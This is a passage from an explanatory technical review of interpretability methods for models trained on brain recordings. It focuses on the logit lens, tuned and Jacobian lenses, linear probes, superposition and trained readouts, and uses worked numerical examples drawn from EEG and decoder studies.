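# Mechanistic interpretability of models trained on brain recordings: the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis

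## Models of brain recordings and what it means to look inside them

A neural-data model is an artificial neural network trained on recordings of brain activity. Some predict something outside the recording, such as the direction in which a monkey moves its hand, the picture in front of a mouse, the words a patient is trying to say, the stage of sleep, or whether a clinician would call the recording abnormal. Others learn to fill in missing pieces of the recording, and researchers adapt them to such predictions afterwards. Both kinds consist of thousands to billions of fitted numbers, and a good accuracy score gives little idea of how the network arrives at its answers.

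*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and turning them into algorithms that people can follow. Researchers in the field first studied image models, then mostly language models, and have since applied three of its tools to brain data. The logit lens applies a model's own final prediction step to an earlier layer. A sparse autoencoder splits a layer's activity into a large dictionary of components, only a few of which are active at a time. In circuit analysis, researchers look for the parts of a network that cause a particular output.

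### The recordings

A spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron fires. Electrodes in the tissue pick up the pulses, and software assigns each one to a neuron. The recording becomes a list of firing times, or a table of zeros and ones showing whether each neuron fired in each one-millisecond bin. *Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers* (D'Agostino, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) describes such data as sparse and dominated by Poisson-like variability, so the spike count varies when the same stimulus is repeated. The paper uses ten public datasets from mice, macaques and ferrets, and the median number of neurons per session ranges from 5 to about 1,000 across datasets.

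Calcium imaging films neurons that carry a fluorescent protein, which brightens after the cell fires. One sample is one neuron's brightness in one frame, relative to its baseline. The signal is slower and less direct than a recording of spikes, but experimenters can restrict the protein to a chosen genetic type of cell, so they know which type they are filming.

Intracranial EEG measures voltage from electrodes on or inside the human brain, often a thousand or more times a second. Most recordings come from patients being assessed for epilepsy surgery. Clinicians place the electrodes according to each patient's medical needs, and a study may have only a few participants.

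Scalp EEG measures voltage through the skull. Each sample sums the activity of enormous numbers of neurons, and eye movements, muscles and poor electrode contact add noise. Unlabelled EEG is fairly plentiful, but labelled EEG is scarce. *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data* (Jiang, Zhao and Lu, 2024) reports that datasets for a specific task usually cover few participants and less than tens of hours.

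Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen by taking a three-dimensional image of the brain every second or two. The signal lags neural activity by several seconds and is also affected by head movement, breathing and heartbeat. Studies that try to determine what someone saw or heard tend to scan a few people for many hours, while population studies scan thousands briefly.

### One recording on its way through a model

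LaBraM, the EEG model that Jiang and colleagues introduced, is a convenient example. Suppose the model must label a ten-second clip of 23-channel clinical EEG as normal or abnormal. At 200 samples a second, the clip is a table of 23 × 2,000 numbers. LaBraM cuts each channel into one-second patches, 230 in all, and a few convolutional layers turn each patch into a token, which is a list of 200 numbers in the smallest version. The model then adds two learned vectors to each token, one for the patch's position in time and one for its electrode.

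The tokens go through 12 transformer layers in this version. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms each token separately. After the last layer, the model averages the 230 lists of numbers into one, and the output head maps that list to a prediction.

The list of numbers that a network produces at one layer for one token is an activation. A transformer layer adds its result to the activation it received. If hₗ is a token's activation after layer l and Fₗ is what that layer computes, then

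hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁),

and the final activation is the original token plus the contributions of all the layers. This running sum is the residual stream. It has the same width all the way up, so a researcher can take an activation from the middle and pass it straight to the output head. Recurrent networks, which many speech decoders use, work through the recording in time order and carry a state from one moment to the next. They usually have no such sum running through their layers, and a tool that relies on one needs rethinking there.

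POYO+, the model in *Multi-Session, Multi-Task Neural Decoding from Distinct Cell-Types and Brain Regions* (Azabou, Pan and colleagues, 2025), reads calcium imaging from the mouse visual cortex. It makes one token for every neuron at every time step, combining the neuron's brightness with a learned vector that identifies the neuron. Because the number of neurons varies from session to session (half the sessions have fewer than 62), an attention layer first compresses these tokens into a fixed set of summary tokens. A query token for each value to be predicted then gathers information from the summary tokens, and a linear output head for that task turns the result into a prediction. For one second of a drifting grating, a moving pattern of stripes, the model produces 62 outputs: 30 for running speed, 30 for pupil position, and one each for the orientation and temporal frequency of the stripes.

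### The model families and how well they work

POYO+ learns from labels on twelve tasks at once. Its forerunner POYO, from *A Unified, Scalable Framework for Neural Population Decoding* (2023), also learned from labels, using spikes from monkeys. *BrainWideBench* (2026) still uses POYO+ as a baseline for transfer between animals, and *OmniMouse* (2026) compares it with models trained on 150 billion neural tokens. Speech decoders learn from labels too. In a typical one, convolutional layers summarise short windows of intracranial signal, recurrent layers process the summaries in sequence, and the output head predicts speech sounds or audio.

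The EEG models are foundation models, pretrained on large unlabelled collections and later adapted to tasks. Usually, the network learns to predict hidden parts of the signal. When Jiang and colleagues tried this on the raw waveform, training failed to converge. They instead began by training a tokenizer that matches each patch to the nearest entry in a learned codebook, using the patch's Fourier spectrum as the target. Their model, LaBraM, then predicts the codebook entries of the hidden patches. *REVE* (El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the raw waveform, using an absolute-error loss because squared error gives noise too much weight. Its Base version has 22 layers of width 512, according to *EEGDash Corpus* (2026), and trains on ten-second clips with 55% of the signal hidden. CBraMod has a similar goal but a much smaller network.

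SleepFM learns by contrast, bringing together its representations of different signals from the same stretch of sleep and pushing apart those from different stretches. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* reports that SleepFM predicts 130 conditions from one night of sleep. Its inputs include heart activity, breathing and leg movements (Bai, 2026, *New AI model predicts disease risk while you sleep*), so a finding inside SleepFM may have nothing to do with the brain.

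| Model | Recording | Scale | Training goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| POYO+ | Calcium imaging, mouse | 1,335 sessions; 8 attention blocks, width 128 | Predict 12 stimulus and behaviour variables |
| Speech decoders | Intracranial, human | Often one patient per model | Predict speech sounds or audio |
| LaBraM | Scalp EEG | About 2,500 hours; 5.8, 46 or 369 million parameters | Predict codes of hidden patches |
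| CBraMod | Scalp EEG | About 9,000 hours; 4.9 million parameters | Reconstruct hidden patches |
| REVE | Scalp EEG | 61,415 hours; 69 million parameters (Base) | Reconstruct hidden patches |
| SleepFM | Overnight sleep recordings | 585,000 hours, about 65,000 people | Match signals from the same stretch of sleep |
| BrainLM | fMRI | About 6,700 hours; up to 650 million parameters | Reconstruct hidden stretches |

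Only the smallest LaBraM is public, as *MAGE* (2026) notes, so outside groups can't look inside the larger ones. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), a successor, scales the same approach to 1.97 billion parameters and 79,910 hours of EEG, but its best fine-tuned result, a mean balanced accuracy of 59.05% over 23 tasks, came from a 46-million-parameter version.

EEG foundation models have a modest advantage over older methods. Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fine-tuned six of them on ten datasets. One failed on almost every task, and the other five finished within six percentage points of EEGNet, a network with 3,400 parameters and no pretraining. Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026), in *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, compared 23 published encoder configurations with randomly initialised copies to isolate the effect of pretraining. Pretraining raised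 Cohen's kappa (0 at chance, 1 for perfect agreement) by 0.070 on average, mostly in sleep staging and clinical tasks. When both versions also received classical descriptors of the signal (power at each frequency, covariance between channels), the gain shrank to 0.002.

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show the models contain nothing else. REVE kept a gain of 0.066 on event-related potentials, the brief responses that follow a stimulus. But they also pretrained a small REVE on scrambled EEG that preserved only power spectra and the relations between channels, and this model transferred to real EEG as well as one pretrained on the original recordings (0.349 against 0.347). Researchers who find an intriguing component inside an EEG model should probably first check whether it is just power in some frequency band.

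The word "decoder" causes confusion in this literature because it has several meanings. A brain decoder turns a recording into what the person or animal did, saw, said or imagined. Most language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position draws only on earlier ones. REVE's decoder is the small network that reconstructs the hidden patches during pretraining, which users discard afterwards. A sparse autoencoder's decoder is the half that rebuilds the activation from its components. A brain decoder may contain no transformer decoder. Zhang and Li (2025) found in *Transformer-based EEG Decoding* that EEG researchers mostly use the transformer's encoder half, since their tasks seldom involve generating a sequence.

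### Features, superposition and probes in two dimensions

If a layer has only two units, each activation is a pair of numbers that can be drawn as an arrow on graph paper. A feature is a direction on the paper that represents one property of the input. For example, (1, 0) could represent the alpha rhythm, a wave of about 10 Hz that grows when people close their eyes, and (0, 1) could represent a muscle twitch. These directions are at right angles, so the amount of one feature does not affect the measurement of the other.

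A third property, such as an epileptic discharge, needs a third direction. Three directions cannot all be at right angles on a flat sheet, but they can lie 120 degrees apart, like the blades of a wind turbine: (1, 0) for alpha, (−½, √3/2) for the twitch and (−½, −√3/2) for the discharge. The dot product of an activation with each direction gives a reading of how much of that property is present. With alpha alone at strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. If the network sets negative values to zero, as many do, only alpha's reading remains, and it is correct. With alpha and the twitch both at strength 1, the activation is (½, √3/2) and the readings are ½, ½ and −1. Setting the −1 to zero leaves the right two properties, but at half their strength. With all three equally present, their contributions cancel and every reading is 0.

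The superposition hypothesis holds that real networks do this on a large scale, storing more features than they have dimensions, which works because few features occur together. If so, single units are poor guides to what a network represents. In the example, the first unit goes up with alpha and down with both of the other properties. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call a unit that encodes several features polysemantic. Neurons in the brain can also encode several features. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the example of dopamine neurons that encode both the value and the salience of a stimulus. A model trained on neural data may therefore be combining signals that were already mixed.

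A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers collect activations a for clips whose labels they know, fit weights w and an offset b so that w·a + b is positive for one label and negative for the other, and test the probe on held-out clips. High accuracy means the activations contain the property in an easily readable form. Low accuracy is harder to interpret because it depends on the probe's input. In *LaBraM at Scale*, keeping the patches separate instead of averaging them raised probe accuracy from 44.74% to 49.61% across 26 models, and Širca and colleagues attribute much of the poor reputation of frozen EEG models to the same averaging.

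### What is encoded, what is used, what is biological

The weakest claim about what a neural-data model has learned is that the network encodes some information. A stronger claim is that the network uses that information to produce its output, and the strongest is that the information reflects the biology of interest rather than the recording equipment or the particular person.

POYO+ is a clear example of encoding. Azabou and colleagues did not give the model the genetic line of the mouse in each session, yet a linear probe on its activations identified the correct line out of 13 with 67.93% accuracy, compared with 56% for a probe on standard firing statistics. For brain area, with six options, the accuracies were 59.81% and 36.47%.

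None of this shows whether POYO+ uses cell type when it predicts the orientation of a grating. On the graph paper, an output head might use only the horizontal coordinate. A probe could then recover some property perfectly from the vertical coordinate, even though removing that property would not change the prediction. To test whether the model uses a property, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

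It is also not certain that the probe found cell type. Each mouse belongs to one genetic line, and mice contributed about five sessions each on average. Azabou and colleagues do not mention keeping all of a mouse's sessions in either the training or the test data, so some of the accuracy could come from recognising individual mice. The lines also differ widely in how many neurons a session captures, which could also have helped the probe. However, the activations grouped inhibitory lines together and separated medial from lateral visual areas, which recognising individual mice would not obviously produce.

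A network can also use information that has little to do with the biology under study. Širca and colleagues set groups of electrodes to zero in two datasets of real and imagined movement. Most models lost more accuracy without electrodes that should not matter than without those expected to carry the movement signal. They write that the models were probably using signals from eye movement.

### Data without a vocabulary

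Language models are easier to interpret than models of brain recordings in one basic respect, because their output is words. Anyone can read an intermediate prediction, and if a feature stands for place names, the passages that activate it most will be full of them. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) points out that neural recordings have no predefined vocabulary. LaBraM's codebook resembles a vocabulary only in form. In LaBraM++, a later variant presented in *Advancing Brainwave Modeling with a Codebook-Based Foundation Model* (2025), the codebook has 8,192 unnamed entries of 64 numbers each.

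There are also few people who can interpret brain recordings by eye. A trained neurologist will recognise a blink or a seizure in an EEG, but many patterns are unfamiliar, and hardly anyone can look at a table of spikes and tell what it represents. Researchers therefore compare features with the labels that came with the data, such as the stimulus, the diagnosis or the patient's age, which limits them to properties that somebody thought to write down. Ba notes that a person usually has to label the extracted components, and asks whether those components are the true ones.

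Unlike words in text, the inputs also change from one recording to the next. The seventeenth neuron in one session is generally a different cell from the seventeenth in the next, and EEG caps vary in the number and position of their electrodes. REVE's training data contain 396 electrode names, and the model handles them by taking each electrode's coordinates as input. POYO+ learns a separate vector for every neuron and another for every session. These methods make it possible to train on many recordings together, but they also give the network direct information about which recording it is processing. Before calling a feature biological, a researcher has to rule out that it merely identifies the recording.

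## The logit lens: reading a middle layer through the output head

A model normally applies its output head only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same head to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This is possible because the residual stream has the same width at every layer.

The calculation has four steps. Run the model on an input and save the activation hₗ after layer l. Apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the activation to a standard spread. Multiply the result by the output head W, which has one row of weights for each possible answer, to get one score per answer, called a logit. Then apply softmax, which exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, turning them into probabilities. Wang (2025), in *LogitLens4LLMs*, gives the method in one line, which in the notation used here is

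pₗ = softmax(W · Norm(hₗ)).

At the last layer this is simply the model's output. At an earlier layer it leaves out whatever the later layers would have added.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about the language model GPT-2. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right general kind, and the reading was often close to the final answer well before the last layer. Partway through the network, the top guess for completing "aut" was "oreceptor", and it became the correct "oregressive" only in later layers. The post described the lens as showing only some of what goes on inside the model.

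### A worked example

Suppose a brain decoder classifies a monkey's hand as moving left, moving right or resting, and its activations are only two numbers. The output head has the rows (2, 0) for left, (0, 2) for right and (−1, −1) for rest. The example skips the normalisation because, with only two numbers, it would remove everything except which one is larger.

Suppose the activation in the middle of the network is (0.5, 1). Its dot products with the three rows are 1, 2 and −1.5, and softmax turns these into 26% for left, 72% for right and 2% for rest, so the lens gives "right". The later layers then add (1.5, −0.5). The final activation is (2, 0.5), the logits are 4, 1 and −2.5, and the model predicts "left" with 95% probability. It looks as though the first half of the network favoured the wrong answer and the second half corrected it.

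Because the final activation is a sum, each final logit is a sum too. If wₜ is the output head's row for answer t, and Fₖ is what layer k adds, then

wₜ · h_final = wₜ · h₀ + wₜ · F₁ + wₜ · F₂ + … + wₜ · F_L.

This is direct logit attribution. In the example, the middle activation contributes 1 to the logit for left and the later layers contribute 3. For right, the contributions are 2 and −1. Researchers can split each layer's share further, down to single units. In a real model, the final normalisation divides every contribution by a number that depends on the whole activation, so researchers hold that number at its actual value to make the contributions sum exactly to the logit. The method counts only direct contributions, so it misses a component that works entirely by changing what a later layer does.

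The signs matter when there are many components. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split the predictions of 18 language models this way and found that the contributions against the predicted word were typically seven times as large as the net total in its favour. Adding up absolute sizes made a single prediction seem to depend on 3,000 to 200,000 components, while measuring against the net total reduced this to dozens. In a 12-layer model, Oskin then kept just eight components at the position making the prediction and set the others there to zero. The model still produced the same word, which it never did in 115 attempts that kept eight random components instead.

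### When the axes are swapped

Suppose that the middle layer of the monkey decoder stores its two numbers in the opposite order, with right first and left second. The activation (0.5, 1) then means 1 for left and 0.5 for right. In the output head's order, this is (1, 0.5), which gives logits of 2, 1 and −1.5. The middle layer therefore already favoured left, at 72%, and the lens reading was wrong. The later layers still add (1.5, −0.5), but (0.5, −0.5) of that only switches the numbers to the output head's order, and the remaining (1, 0) strengthens the existing preference for left. Every number in the original calculation is unchanged, so neither the logit lens nor direct logit attribution can distinguish this case from a real correction.

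nostalgebraist's post mentions this possibility. If each layer rotated its activations, the model could compute exactly the same thing and the lens would stop working. The post suggests two reasons why this mostly doesn't happen in GPT-2: each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes.

That is only a tendency, and in some models it is weak. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that activations vary in increasingly different directions as layers get further apart, often with a sharp change at the end of the model. In two of the models they tried, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the word the lens ranked highest was often the input word in more than half the layers. They also averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared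 them with the model's average output using the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The gap was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the average final outputs of a small and a large model from one family.

Their solution, the tuned lens, inserts a small trained map for each layer before the output head:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ).

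The matrix Aₗ converts the coordinates, and in the example it could swap the two numbers back. The vector bₗ makes up for what the later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues keep the model itself frozen and choose Aₗ and bₗ to minimise the average, over many inputs, of

KL(p_final ‖ pₗ) = Σₜ p_final(t) · log[p_final(t) / pₗ(t)],

which is zero when the lens gives exactly the model's final probabilities. In the example, the raw reading is 1.6 bits away from the final output. Swapping the axes reduces this to 0.3 bits, and adding b = (1, 0) reduces it to zero.

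Training a full set of maps takes under an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the correct answer, so the training objective doesn't favor learning information that the model lacks.

The more serious problem is that training can improve the lens's score without improving its reading of the middle layer. Adding (1, 0) in the example did this by copying something that the later layers do. Like a linear probe, a trained lens may also pick up information that the model never uses, such as eye position in monkeys that look where they are about to reach. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, makes the related point that the tuned lens mainly shows what the model is likely to predict, not what it is computing at that layer.

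Belrose and colleagues tested whether their lens relied on directions in the activation that the model doesn't use. They searched for the directions that most affected the lens's output, then replaced each one in the model's activation with its average value. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter model, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is good evidence that the lens uses directions the model also uses. It is weaker evidence about when the model computes its answer, because a lens can use the right directions and still output an answer that the model has not yet computed.

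### How much a trained lens recovers

The gain from training the lens varies a lot between layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) measured how often each lens's top guess was the correct next word in a 12-layer language model. Training raised that rate from 3.0% to 9.0% after the first layer and from 10.8% to 19.0% around the middle, where the gain was largest. After the last layer, the trained and untrained lenses both scored 39.0%.

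*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports a much bigger improvement. A learned linear lens raised accuracy in the middle layers from about 0.05 to 0.08 with raw decoding to between 0.30 and 0.36. The model was a specially built 12-layer transformer whose training pushed its units to switch cleanly on or off, so I would not expect the same jump in an ordinary network. About 35% of its feed-forward units remained unreadable even with the learned lens.

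Oskin also traced how this model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The raw lens showed relevant words only in the last three layers. The tuned lens showed them about six layers earlier, where it decoded one unit's output as "opposite".

It is hard to know how far to trust such early readings. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the tuned lens mostly gives very common words in early layers, while the logit lens mostly gives rare ones, probably just because most of the vocabulary is rare. The paper checked whether training the lens had introduced a bias towards common words and concluded that it had not. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, came to a different conclusion about Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they removed b, a fixed offset that ignores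 the input, from the tuned lens in roughly the first third of the network, its readings became almost identical to those of the logit lens. The tuned lens's improvement in those layers therefore came from b, and one would expect such an offset to produce common words.

Both papers may be right about the models they studied. But removing b is an easy check, and it seems particularly worthwhile for brain decoders. If most training clips show a resting animal, a fixed offset will make the lens output "rest" at every early layer, whatever the recording contains.

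Training the lens doesn't always help with inputs other than text, either. *LatentLens* (2026) tested four models that feed image patches into a language model. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points in one model and lowered it in the other three.

### Lenses that need no training

Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens, which measures the conversion between layers instead of fitting it to the output. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives how much one number in the final activation changes when a researcher slightly changes one number in hₗ. They average these tables over 1,000 passages of text, including the effects on later positions in each passage, to get a single matrix Jₗ per layer. The reading is then

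softmax(W · Norm(Jₗhₗ)),

and the logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ leaves the activation unchanged.

The monkey decoder shows why this can behave differently from a tuned lens. Suppose the later layers do the same thing to every input. They might swap the axes back and add (1, 0), in which case the middle layer already meant "left". They might instead leave the axes alone and add (1.5, −0.5), in which case it meant "right". A tuned lens can learn either rule perfectly, so it gives the final answer in both cases. A Jacobian ignores the added constants, because they don't depend on the activation, and keeps only the swap, if there is one.

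| Lens | Middle layer means "left" (axes swapped) | Middle layer means "right" (axes unchanged) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | right | right |
| Tuned lens | left | left |
| Jacobian lens | left | right |

Real layers are more complicated, but experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 support the same conclusion. For one question that the model had to answer in steps, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way up. Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens found that step most reliably and the tuned lens least reliably. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. Yet the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the final output through most of the network,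 so agreement with the output is a poor way to choose a lens for studying intermediate steps.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains mathematically why averaging slopes works. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the average slope equals the slope of the best-fitting linear map. Real activations are not Gaussian and real layers are not linear, and the paper works out how each difference shifts the result. The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or something the lens fails to read.

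In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin avoids training in another way. For each layer, he places a candidate word at the same position in many different texts and averages the resulting activations to build a dictionary in that layer's own coordinates. He used this method to test whether one component passes information to another. When he read the sender through the output head and the receiver in its own layer's coordinates, the correlation was −0.02, suggesting no connection. When he read both in the receiver's coordinates, it was 0.28. A failed reading can therefore mean either that the information is absent or that the coordinates are wrong.

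### What a reading leaves out

Even with perfect coordinates, a lens can only rank the answers that the output head can give. Suppose the monkey decoder's activations had a third number, with a weight of zero in all three rows. The lens would give the same reading whatever that number was. But a later layer could copy that number into the first position and change the answer, so the model can depend on information that the logit lens doesn't show.

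Even a language model's vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens limits what the lens can show. In Gurnee and colleagues' work, the idea of blackmail showed up as the fragments "black" and "ext", because the word is not a single token. When they rebuilt activations from small sets of the Jacobian lens's word directions, usually 25 at most, these never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. A brain decoder with three possible answers restricts the lens far more. If the decoder encodes the patient's age, the lens can show this only as a push towards left, right or rest.

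A lens reading, like a probe's accuracy, is not causal evidence. In one example, *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies the lens to the activation at the word "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that activation into a sentence about which city the Colosseum is in changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", although the top reading would have suggested "France".

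The logit lens is most useful for suggesting what to test. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied small transformers that follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. In one model, the lens showed each intermediate entity at the matching position in the chain, which suggested that the model worked through the steps in order. To test this, they took 64 chains of 14 steps, longer than any in training, and replaced the activation at the fifth position with one from a chain that had started from a different entity. In 73.4% of cases, the model gave the answer that followed from the replacement.

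## Lenses for models whose output is not words

The logit lens needs a residual stream that runs from the middle of the network to an output head trained on the final activation, but it doesn't need a vocabulary. The head of a neural-data model may give class scores, a quantity such as running speed, or an entry in a codebook, and a reading from an earlier layer means something different in each case. For models with no usable head, researchers train a separate readout.

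### Class heads

The monkey decoder in the previous section had a class head with three outputs. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the logit lens to an image classifier, which adds one extra token to the image patches and classifies the image from that token alone. The paper applies the classifier head to this token at each layer and records the first layer where the correct class scores highest.

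EEG models often average all their tokens before the head. If the head is linear, with weights w and offset b, the order of these two steps doesn't matter:

w · (1/N) Σ hᵢ + b = (1/N) Σ (w · hᵢ + b).

A researcher can therefore read every token separately. In LaBraM this would give a score for each electrode in each second, a map of what pushes the model towards "abnormal". The equality fails if a normalisation step comes between the averaging and the head. After a few attention steps, a token also contains information from other electrodes, so a high score at one electrode doesn't mean the abnormality was recorded there.

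Often the head exists only after fine-tuning. Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, gave SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM each a new linear head with one output, which classifies recordings as normal or abnormal. They trained the head alone for two or three epochs and then the whole network. Before they added the head, the models had no output for "abnormal", so the lens was undefined. After fine-tuning, the lens describes a network whose layers have changed. Training only the head leaves the encoder unchanged, but then the earlier layers have not been trained to share the head's coordinates.

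### Predicted quantities

POYO+ predicts running speed with a linear head, and Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned LaBraM to predict gait. The lens reading for such a head is w · hₗ + b, in the head's output units. There is no softmax, so if the reading is 4 cm/s at a middle layer and 10 cm/s at the last, the layers in between contributed 6 cm/s. Some speech decoders predict spectrogram frames, which list the sound energy at each frequency for a short moment. For these decoders, a reading from an early layer would be a rough spectrogram that a researcher could turn into sound.

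A single number is harder to interpret than a set of probabilities. A classifier that can't distinguish left from right can give each 50%. A regression head trained on squared error does best without that kind of information by predicting the average, so a reading of 10 cm/s from an early layer may mean that the animal is running at 10 cm/s or that the layer contains nothing about speed. A constant offset that later layers would have removed also shifts the predicted speed and can even make it negative, whereas adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. It therefore seems better to check whether readings rise and fall with the true speed across many clips than to judge any one value.

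### Codebooks

LaBraM's pretraining is the closest to that of a language model. A linear classifier followed by softmax maps each final activation to probabilities over the codebook entries, so the logit lens formula applies unchanged. Applying it at an earlier layer would give the codes that the model would predict for a masked patch if it stopped at that layer. The classifier is available before any fine-tuning.

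The training loss counts only hidden patches, so the head is not trained on visible ones. A reading at a visible patch could also just repeat the code of the input, as Belrose and colleagues saw with input words in two language models. At a hidden patch, the model replaces the signal with one learned vector, so the reading before the first layer can depend only on the electrode and the time. That reading is a useful baseline, because only departures from it can reflect the recording.

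The codes themselves are harder to interpret. LaBraM's tokenizer has a decoder that turns codes back into Fourier spectra, but it passes them through several transformer layers, so a code's spectrum can depend on its neighbours. Averaging the spectra of all real patches that share a code would be simpler. The codes may also be poor, since *Advancing Brainwave Modeling with a Codebook-Based Foundation Model* reports several mathematical flaws in how LaBraM trains them. *Tokenizing Single-Channel EEG with Time-Frequency Motif Learning* (2025) describes how users discard the tokenizer after pretraining and fine-tune only the transformer. Reattaching the pretraining head to a fine-tuned model may give misleading readings, because fine-tuning has changed the transformer's layers but not the head.

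*BandVQ* (2026) uses one transformer with a separate codebook and head for each frequency band. Each head trains only on sequences from its own band, so reading another band's activations through it would mean little. SleepFM's contrastive pretraining has no fixed set of outputs to choose from, so a lens needs a fine-tuned head.

### When cross-attention comes between

In many models, a second network produces the output, using cross-attention to draw on the encoder's activations. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) point out in *DecoderLens* that no residual stream connects the two networks, so the logit lens is undefined for the encoder. POYO+ has a similar gap, so the lens can follow the query token that leads to the head, but not the summary tokens that the query draws information from.

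Their solution is to stop the encoder early, apply its final normalisation and pass the result to the entire decoder, which writes a full output. They tried this on Whisper, a speech recogniser. In a version with a 24-layer encoder, stopping at any of the first seven layers gave empty text, stopping at the next few gave irrelevant words, and from about layer 15 the transcript was mostly right. In one sentence, the layer-15 transcript had "not news" instead of "not in use", and the error disappeared at layer 21.

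*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to a 32-layer Whisper. The results were messier, and correct text appeared in later layers. Most layers up to 22 produced empty text or punctuation, and only the last two reliably produced fluent, correct transcripts. The layers in between could produce text that was fluent but wrong. When a speaker said "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". About 60% of samples fell into repetition loops. In Qwen2-Audio, which connects a Whisper encoder to a language model, the phrase "Kids are talking by the door" appeared in 390 of 400 files, whatever the language.

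The decoder was evidently supplying much of this text. Langedijk and colleagues show this more clearly in a small model that solves logic formulas. Given random noise, its decoder still wrote variables and truth values in the correct order. About 29% of correctly formatted answers were right by chance, and answers decoded from the first two encoder layers were right no more often. Anyone using this lens on a brain-to-text model would need the same control, since a language model can write a plausible sentence even when the recording contributes nothing.

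The results of a logit lens also depend on which layers researchers count as part of the output head. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, studied a language model that repeats four blocks many times before running two final ones. On arithmetic questions, the output head alone decoded the fourth block's activation into words like "friendships" and "unity", but adding the two final blocks to the head produced digits. For the first block's activation, the head alone produced digits, while adding the final blocks produced "answer" and "clarification". Researchers face the same choice with a brain decoder whose head has several layers.

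### Training a readout instead

No one appears to have published a use of the logit lens on a brain decoder. Published work relies on probes and trained readouts, probably because, as described above, output heads are often added late, cross-attention or recurrence breaks the path to the output, and a model with two or three classes has few logits to read. Recordings also come with labels, which makes a probe easy to train.

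A trained readout can predict the frequency content of the signal behind a token, as well as a label. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues built a spectral decoder, a small multilayer network that does this from one token's activation while the encoder stays frozen. For each of 64 frequency bins covering 0 to 64 Hz, it predicts an amplitude, which is the strength of that frequency, and a phase, which is the wave's position in its cycle. The network predicts the cosine and sine of the phase because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same phase but far apart as numbers. In REVE and LaBraM a token covers one second of one channel, while SleepFM's tokens average over channels.

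The clinical EEG data came from 3,036 people, and each person's data appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets. The R² (share of variance explained) of the amplitude predictions was 0.816 for SleepFM, 0.783 for REVE and 0.772 for LaBraM. The predictions did not recover phase for any of the three models. The cosine similarity between predicted and true phase was at most 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match and random guesses average 0.

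Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues attribute the missing phase to pretraining that ignores shifts in time. This is plausible for SleepFM but less so for REVE, which reconstructs the raw waveform, and LaBraM, whose codebook is trained on phase as well as amplitude. The readout may instead be too small. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues mention a more expressive one as a possible remedy.

The amplitude scores also need some caution, because EEG power falls with frequency in nearly everyone. A readout that had learned only the typical spectrum might explain part of the variance, and the paper gives no score for an untrained encoder. Like any probe, the spectral decoder shows only that the spectrum can be decoded from the activations. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues suggest applying it to single directions as well as to whole activations. But comparing an activation's decoded spectrum before and after a change,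 as they do in their steering experiments, is safer because the decoder is a nonlinear network trained only on real activations.

### Readout or depth

Classifiers often do better when they use a middle layer of a frozen EEG model instead of the last one. Fu, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models*, asked whether the last layer is worse or whether people summarise it badly. They froze CBraMod, REVE, LaBraM, LUNA and CSBrain and trained linear classifiers on three tasks. One was recognising imagined movements, and the other two used brief brain responses, the N170 to faces and the N400 to unexpected words.

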